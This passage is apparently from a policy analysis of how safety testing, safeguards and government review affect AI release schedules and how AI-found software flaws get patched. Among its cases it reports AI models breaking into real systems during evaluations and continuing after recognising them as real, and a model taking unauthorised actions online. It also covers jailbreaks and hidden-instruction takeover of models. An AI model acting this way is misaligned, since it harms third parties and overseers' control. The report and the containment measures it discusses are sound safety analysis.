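
- tests that the developer has decided to finish first, such as measuring whether the model can write exploits
- safeguards and security measures that must be ready before outsiders use the model
- public benchmarks and defensive tools, which the developer or anyone else can build while the other work goes on.

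Advocates of open evaluation want more benchmarks and tools without delaying releases. This is possible if the work stays off the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order before release.

### A worked schedule

In this hypothetical schedule, a developer finishes training a model on day 0.

| Work | Starts | Takes | Ends | Required before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
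| Capability tests | Day 0 | 14 days | Day 14 | Yes |
| Securing the model and its systems | Day 0 | 25 days | Day 25 | Yes |
| Building safeguards | Day 0 | 30 days | Day 30 | Yes |
| Outside testing of the safeguards | Day 30 | 10 days | Day 40 | Yes |
| New public benchmark | Day 0 | 35 days | Day 35 | No |
| Scanning tool for defenders | Day 0 | 60 days | Day 60 | No |

The developer can release the model on day 40. The benchmark is ready five days earlier, so it doesn't delay the release. The scanning tool isn't ready until day 60, so the developer has to either delay the release by 20 days or leave defenders without the tool for that time.

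Halving the time spent on capability tests does not bring the release forward, because the tests already end on day 14, before the safeguards are ready. Shortening the work on safeguards by 20 days brings the release forward by only 15, because securing the systems then becomes the slowest task, at 25 days.

Test results can also delay a release. Suppose the capability tests show on day 14 that the model is more dangerous than expected, and the safeguards need another 20 days. The release moves to day 60, although the tests took no longer than planned. The developer could have avoided this delay only by skipping the tests or accepting the risk.

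### Fable 5: nine weeks of waiting and 18 days of suspension

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, nine weeks later. Fable 5 uses a newer model, so ordinary development probably explains part of the gap. But on 2 June Anthropic was still citing the lack of safeguards, as CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

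Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testing overlapped with this work. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to break the safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

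Anthropic released Fable 5 sooner by launching it with a very broad biology classifier and refining the classifier afterwards. Waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The broad classifier also blocked harmless biology questions.

Government export controls caused the suspension. Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. The government responded on 12 June, three days after the launch, by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

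Anthropic disputed the danger, noting that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that if governments recalled models over a single narrow bypass, leading developers could release almost nothing. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed that the bypass was minor but acknowledged knowing little about the specifics. The government's letter to Anthropic had given no details of the concern.

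During the 18-day suspension, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Some of the suspension therefore went into safeguards and testing, but only because the government had already stopped access.

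The episode may also have slowed a competitor. Techzine thought it had prompted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, though this was the outlet's impression and did not come from OpenAI.

### The shared jailbreak scale

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In June 2026, developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was working on a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* called the scale a standardised benchmark, but it contains no test tasks.

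Anthropic published an early draft in July. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort attackers need to turn it into a working attack
- how easily they can find out about it.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious that December if no other tool could find the flaw then, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. If Anthropic's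 comparison with other models is right, Amazon's jailbreak would also be at or near the bottom of the scale.

An agreed scale might have shortened the suspension, because both sides would have known from the start that they needed to compare Fable 5 with other models. Someone would still have had to make that comparison, and the one published in June came from Fable 5's own developer.

The Frontier Model Forum published a similar scale in November, which scores each of the four points from zero to three. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Developers and governments therefore still had no settled standard in early December.

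### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release in 27 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

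OpenAI began security work immediately, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

OpenAI strengthened the safeguards over the same weeks. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, and added monitors that can stop the model when it seems to exceed its authority.

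Evaluation continued alongside this work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

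OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it "strengthened and tested protections". Safeguards and security therefore seem to have taken most of the 27 days, with testing partly in parallel, though OpenAI did not say how many days each part took. A few days of evaluation had shown that the stronger protections were necessary, as in the hypothetical case where a test result moves the release to day 60. Two days before the launch, OpenAI still declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Outsiders cannot calculate how long the delay was without the original plan.

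OpenAI also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It held back a large training run for later versions of Astra until 28 August, so part of the delay may affect models that come after Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model like Astra must also pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as intended, before the company uses it internally.

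Limiting Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers let OpenAI release the rest of the model sooner. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's Claude Security tool likewise began to use Mythos 5 in August, two months after Fable 5's first general release. Neither company delayed its public release for defensive tools, but many defenders got the tools after the public got the model.

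### How long outside evaluators get

In their announcements, neither company said how many days outsiders had with these models. Anthropic mentioned only weeks and thousands of hours for Fable 5, and the hours include its own teams' work. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to reach 2,000 hours. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. If these testers started that day, they had at most 27 days, and fewer with the finished safeguards.

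Automated tests fit easily into such a period. The 898 tasks in ExploitGym have a limit of two hours each, so a tester who runs 100 at a time can finish in about 18 hours. People need much longer to find new ways past the safeguards, and they can do it properly only when the safeguards are nearly complete. If a developer finishes the safeguards late but keeps its release date, these testers have less time.

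The US government's CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI agreed that month to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. All of these agreements are voluntary.

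### Why new tests arrive late

The lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities changes about every seven weeks, so it will change about twice during the three months it can take to build a benchmark. If designers set the benchmark's difficulty by the best model at the start, it may already be too easy when it appears.

Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a group whose members build the models, told a committee of the US Congress in June that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation (*The AI Security Landscape*). David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it gains if customers distrust public benchmarks. Slater wants tests that resemble real company networks and measure how much effort an attack takes. Such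 tests take longer to build than a list of puzzles.

OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench suggests that it is quicker to keep the harness and grading and replace only the flaws. The company built the new version from flaws disclosed between June and August and had results by 1 September. But a score from 20 tasks is imprecise. If a model solves half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), about 11 percentage points. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, so OpenAI could not safely publish the successful runs immediately.

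The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust Fable 5's classifiers at any time after release, so an outside tester's score may not apply a month later. Testers who switch the classifiers off measure a model that the public cannot use.

Testing models publicly after release avoids delay. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On one benchmark, hidden instructions took control of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases and of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3%. Companies can use these results to choose a model, and developers can use them to improve their next models. But the results come too late to affect the decision to release the models tested. This matters most for open-weight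 models such as Nemotron.

### When tests reach real systems

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, after it had begun checking its records for anything similar to the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI had just disclosed. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

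The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises in test environments run by Irregular, an outside partner. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

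Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. Reuters reported on 31 August that external evaluations had resumed after "several weeks", so the halt to outside testing lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic did not link the halt to a delay of any particular model, but an unreleased model that needed an outside cyber test during the halt would have had to wait for the test or skip it.

Outside testers now have to follow new containment rules, listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

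- They run the test in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- They have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape from it, under close human supervision.
- They confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot complete a task may look for targets elsewhere.
- They tell the model which systems and actions are allowed. An instruction not to use the internet is safer than a statement that there is no internet, which may be wrong.
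- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop any run that leaves the agreed limits.

Some of this work only has to be done once, and testers can do it early. Suppose the outside testers in the hypothetical schedule need seven days to secure their environment. If they start when the safeguards are ready, on day 30, the release moves from day 40 to day 47. If they start a week earlier, the release stays on day 40. Other checks are still needed before each evaluation, and they increase with the number of outside groups, so a developer may be tempted to use fewer testers.

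Containment can also make a test less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need internet access. For those, it will work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

### What governments require

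*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains.

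Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the 30 days are a maximum and that government testing can run alongside a developer's own. The effect on a release therefore depends on when the government gets the model. Suppose the outside testers in the hypothetical schedule count as trusted partners. If the government gets the model on day 0 and uses all 30 days, the partners can start on day 30 as planned. If it gets the model on day 15 and uses all 30 days, they start on day 45 and the release moves to day 55. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. If the government used all 90 days from day 0, the release could not come before day 100.

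The administration finalised the framework in early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Mondaq also expects developers to feel obliged to take part because refusing could damage their reputation or bring national security scrutiny. The export controls on Fable 5 had already shown that the government could stop a model within days of its release. Until the framework is published, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or how long it delays their release.

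The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must also test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Act sets no fixed waiting period and does not require a regulator's approval before release. It may cause little delay for developers that already do this testing, but others will have to add the testing to their schedules.

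### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could shorten the time between the end of development and release, because embedded evaluators can test early versions of a model during training and try each safeguard as engineers finish it. In the hypothetical schedule, if they then need only three days to test the final version, the developer can release it on day 33 instead of day 40.

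Embedded evaluators would still need the last days before release, because developers change models and safeguards until shortly before then, and a test of an earlier version may miss a weakness that the changes introduced. They also need the same containment as anyone else, and each additional person with deep access is a security risk.

The evaluators' independence is harder to protect because they depend on the developer for access and computing power, and perhaps for permission to publish. Their findings would be more credible if someone else paid them, they chose their own tests and they could report a serious problem to a government without the developer's consent. Outside checks are still scarce, since companies were doing much of the testing themselves in November, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

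The closest precedent is Anthropic's work with government testers. The company reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that these partnerships work best when the technical teams cooperate closely. After the suspension of Fable 5, it promised to assign staff to work alongside government evaluators and to give those evaluators computing power. The evaluators remain government employees, which protects their independence better than a contract with the developer would.

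The pledges are too recent for anyone to know how much time embedding saves. The largest saving may come from finding problems early. If an evaluator finds a serious weakness on day 10 instead of day 30, engineers have 20 more days to fix it before the final tests begin.

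## Whether early access leads to repaired software

Giving defenders early access does little good unless the flaws they find are repaired. The most detailed public data come from an Anthropic dashboard, which since May 2026 has tracked what happens to the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models find in open-source software. It excludes flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own products.

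### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic gave these totals on 2 November 2026 and had published no newer count by 21 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review, 3,225 without |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
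| Patched upstream | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The rows do not form a single sequence, because maintainers receive reports by two routes. In the first, outside security firms check each candidate before anyone reports it. They have judged 6,009 candidates to be real flaws, and maintainers have received reports on 1,862 of them (31%). Maintainers already knew about some of the other 4,147, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of time. In the second, Anthropic sends reports without an outside check, often because maintainers asked for everything the model found.

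Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The 629 patches are only 1.7% of all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. If a developer reports 100 flaws and maintainers fix 50, the repair rate per candidate is 50%. If the developer's model then produces 900 more candidates that nobody has checked, the rate falls to 5%, although the maintainers have done nothing differently.

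Many of the candidates are probably real flaws, and an attacker with an equally good model could find them too. Nobody knows how many are real, because the outside firms prioritized the candidates that looked most serious, and their 94% figure may not hold for the rest.

Even the 12% is a rough measure. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. Reports that are wrong, or that maintainers decide not to act on, never count as patched. Maintainers have also had little time to deal with reports that arrived in late October.

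On 22 May, Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. The repair rate has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic's totals grew by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. If Anthropic stopped reporting now, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at that pace, although some of the reports will turn out not to need a patch.

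In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, it was probably missing some patches, and its reports were adding work for people who already had too much. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, since all 1,596 had passed 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, about 61% of the reports would still have had no patch in November. The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Maintainers' limited capacity probably explains much of the gap.

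### VulnCheck's criticism

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity wrote that Glasswing's record looked like "a staggering failure". He counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, with only 15 of them new since September. Over the same two months, duplicates rose from two to 1,670. He found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs he could credit to Anthropic.

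The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a short fingerprint of the finding's details that lets outsiders later confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, compared the ledger with the dashboard and concluded that the 217 are only part of the 629 patched flaws.

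The ledger's other labels support this. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 4,866 disclosed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet disclosed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The disclosed and fixed entries total 5,083, almost exactly matching the 5,087 reported flaws on the dashboard. About 400 patched flaws are therefore probably still labelled "disclosed". Anthropic keeps a flaw's details private until the disclosure period ends, which may be why the label changes late. The gap was similar in June, when Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found 27 fixed entries although Anthropic had already counted 97 patches.

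So 629 is the better count, though outsiders have to trust Anthropic about the flaws it has not yet revealed. The 15 new fixes since September are therefore a poor measure of how fast maintainers are working.

Anthropic labels findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same flaw. If an outsider already knew about the flaw, Anthropic may instead mark the finding as withdrawn. The jump to 1,670 is therefore mostly a correction of Anthropic's own records, though VulnCheck interprets the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity's June analysis offers better evidence of rediscovery, because several patches were older than Anthropic's report. In one case, the security firm AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it.

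The duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but in November it counted only 3,225. If both figures cover the same kind of report, Anthropic has removed about a third as duplicates or withdrawn findings.

VulnCheck also doubts the outside firms' judgment that 94% of reviewed findings were valid, since so many findings have turned out to be duplicates. But Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, along with real flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. The rate shows that the model seldom reports flaws that don't exist, at least among the 17% of candidates reviewed, but it doesn't show how many reports are useful to maintainers. The model also tends to overrate severity. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical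 or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The exploitation figure is harder to interpret. Attackers exploited two of the 442 CVEs, whereas VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4% would predict about six. At that rate, two or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The flaws may be less useful to attackers than most, as VulnCheck suggests. But defenders may also have patched them before attackers could use them, which is the purpose of early access. Many of the CVEs are recent, and attackers may still exploit them. One of the two exploited flaws was serious because it let anyone read the database of a website running the publishing software Ghost without logging in.

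VulnCheck's June analysis is right in its central complaint that Anthropic's models find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. The number of candidate flaws that Anthropic had not reported grew from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and closed the analysis by promoting its products, so it gains from showing that a developer's own figures are unreliable, but that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

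### Companies that repair their own code

Repair has gone much faster where the company searching for flaws also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That is more than ten times the number it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. By November, the maintainers of the 680 open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard had together released 629 patches. Mozilla's fixes for one version of Firefox equal 43% of that number.

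Mozilla's result is good evidence that early access can lead to repairs. A browser maker employs engineers who know the code and can decide which flaws matter most, and it can send updates directly to users. A volunteer maintainer who gets the same number of reports has to fit them around a job and then rely on other companies to pass the fixes on.

The largest number of repairs in Anthropic's May report came from a model on general release. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were fixing their own code. The tool did not yet use Mythos 5, so restricted access played no part in these repairs.

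This weakens the case for restricting a model to get software repaired, because who owns the code seems to matter more than which model found the flaw. But Anthropic did not say how severe the 2,100 flaws were or how many customers were involved. Opus 4.7 may have found mostly easy flaws in code that nobody had scanned before, and Mythos might have found harder ones in the same code. A fair comparison would run both models on the same software and track how many serious flaws the owners repaired.

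Nobody outside the companies can check most of the partners' results. The first partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Both figures count flaws found, not flaws fixed. There are some indirect signs of repair, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. But a company that fixes a flaw on its own servers does not need to tell anyone, and KIberblick points out that such fixes never appear on Anthropic's dashboard.

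The partners have probably made many of the repairs that early access has led to, so the public data may badly understate the total. For each severity level, partners could publish how many flaws they confirmed and how many they fixed within 90 days. That would help outsiders judge the programme without telling attackers where the remaining flaws are.

### curl's experience

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed a contract in spring 2026 for access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Access was delayed for weeks, and eventually someone who already had it scanned curl and sent him the results on 6 May.

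The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 repairs in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than those tools and called the hype around it "primarily marketing". The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that others in the industry replied that curl is unusually well tested, so few serious flaws were left to find. Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. One scan of such a project is weak evidence of how Mythos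 would do on neglected software, but it suggests that a restricted model adds less where maintainers already use public tools.

Curl's main problem by then was the number of reports. Reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared since the spring, but accurate ones kept arriving, and all of the hundreds that curl had received in recent months involved AI. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to rest and work on other things. In the autumn, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would fix 22 flaws. One was so serious that the team brought the release forward to 14 October.

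The overload of reports has also led curl to make some flaws public before they are fixed. Since 26 October, the project has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious flaws stay private. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the public ones, but he saw no other way for the team to cope.

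In November curl received another 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic, this time through OSS Scanner, a free service that the project had chosen to join. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created a flaw | 1 |

VulnCheck had quoted an earlier count, made when the team had assessed only some of the reports. In the final count, only 11% of the 45 reports described a vulnerability, which supports part of VulnCheck's criticism. But 41 described a real problem, and Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Some of the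 suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

He also thought that other people with capable AI tools would probably have found the same flaws if curl had not joined. If so, the service gave curl the reports sooner and all at once, but found no flaws that curl would otherwise have missed.

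Stenberg also describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company whose security scanner had found an old copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. The company asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could replace it safely. Anthropic's dashboard would still count a flaw in that library as patched.

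### Three ways to reduce the burden

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October because it could not check its findings fast enough. The service uses the company's strongest models, including Mythos, so maintainers benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. But Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company as saying it sends the reports "without human review or triage". This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check every report.

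To join, maintainers supply a description of their project and a test environment without internet access, and Anthropic assesses each application. Maintainers had submitted 116 applications by the launch, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). They can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Unchecked findings have no disclosure deadline, so they won't be published on a fixed date if a project falls behind.

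Anthropic tested an early version with 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. Professional penetration testers found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. This is a much better result than curl's, but the tests measured different things. The testers examined only findings that the model had rated as serious, whereas almost all of curl's were minor, and they applied Anthropic's standard, while curl's maintainers applied their own.

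Some maintainers are much happier with the reports than Stenberg is. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said that early AI reports had been appalling. He said Anthropic's, even without human review, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them most useful when they came with a working exploit, because an engineer could then confirm the flaw immediately. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it does little for the overloaded projects where repair is slowest.

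GitHub, which hosts most of the projects concerned, and its parent company Microsoft instead did more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model searched the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reports in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers.

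By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. How this compares with Anthropic's 12% depends on what counts as a patch. Under Anthropic's glossary, a patch counts once it has "landed", which usually means that it is in the project's code, and the pilot's rate is then 56%. But the dashboard describes Anthropic's total as fixes that maintainers have released. Only 14% of the pilot's flaws meet that definition, about the same as Anthropic's rate, though more of the 55 fixes will presumably reach users with the projects' next releases.

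The six projects in the pilot also had advantages that most lack. They had already received support from a GitHub security fund, and their maintainers had agreed to take part. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing project, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to understand a report before starting on a fix. At that rate, curl's 45 reports would take 22 to 45 hours to understand. The checked reports save much of this time, but maintainers still have to review and release each fix. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library, said that the hard part was now fixing flaws, which depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

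Careful checking is also hard to scale. The researchers spent about two days on each project, so checking the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic would take about 1,360 days of work. Several teams could do this, but someone would have to pay them. KIberblick's scanning service also checks every finding before reporting it, and KIberblick says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws the service reported in 15 projects. This self-reported figure comes from a much smaller effort, but it fits the idea that maintainers act on more reports when someone has checked them first.

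Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, takes over more of the repair work through a service called Lightwell. A customer reports a flaw in the version of a library it uses, and Red Hat's engineers assess the flaw, write a fix for that version, and check with the library's maintainers that the fix is acceptable. Red Hat then builds the repaired library, and the customer only has to install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to the service.

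Lightwell adapts fixes to older versions of a library, which the other two don't do. This helps the many companies that run old versions and can't easily move to the newest one. Maintainers still have to consider changes to their own code, but they don't have to adapt each fix themselves. Customers pay for this work and choose which flaws to submit, so small projects that no large company depends on will get less help, as will people who run the same old software without a subscription. Red Hat's total of 400 also isn't a repair rate, because it hasn't been compared with the number of flaws that customers reported.

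Developers and technology companies have also offered money. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund provides $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers, according to SecurityWeek. Credits pay for model use, which helps with drafting and testing patches, but not for maintainers' time. In ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said that grants alone would not solve the problem. He expected more from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that can help many projects sort and process the reports they receive.

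## How long a restriction keeps defenders ahead

By November 2026, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The unpatched flaws become much more dangerous once attackers have a model that can find them too. The value of restricting Mythos Preview therefore depends on how long attackers had to wait for an equally good model after Project Glasswing began on 7 April.

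### Three ways a head start ends

A head start can end because the developer releases the capability to everyone, because a rival offers a similar model, or because someone publishes the weights of one. All three happened to Mythos Preview within five months:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | What still hinders attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 | Safeguards and monitoring |
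| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Safeguards and monitoring |
| Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 25 August | 140 | Refusal training that users can remove |

Releasing a hosted model ends defenders' head start only against attackers who can get past its safeguards. Because the model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can notice these attackers, close their accounts and block their technique. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, but Anthropic had trained a classifier against that method by the time the model returned.

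The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that no developer can do that once the weights are public.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal work. The basic difference between open-weight and closed models does not depend on Anthropic's figures, which come from a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. The failure of simple techniques also does not show that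 Claude's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

### A rival after 16 days

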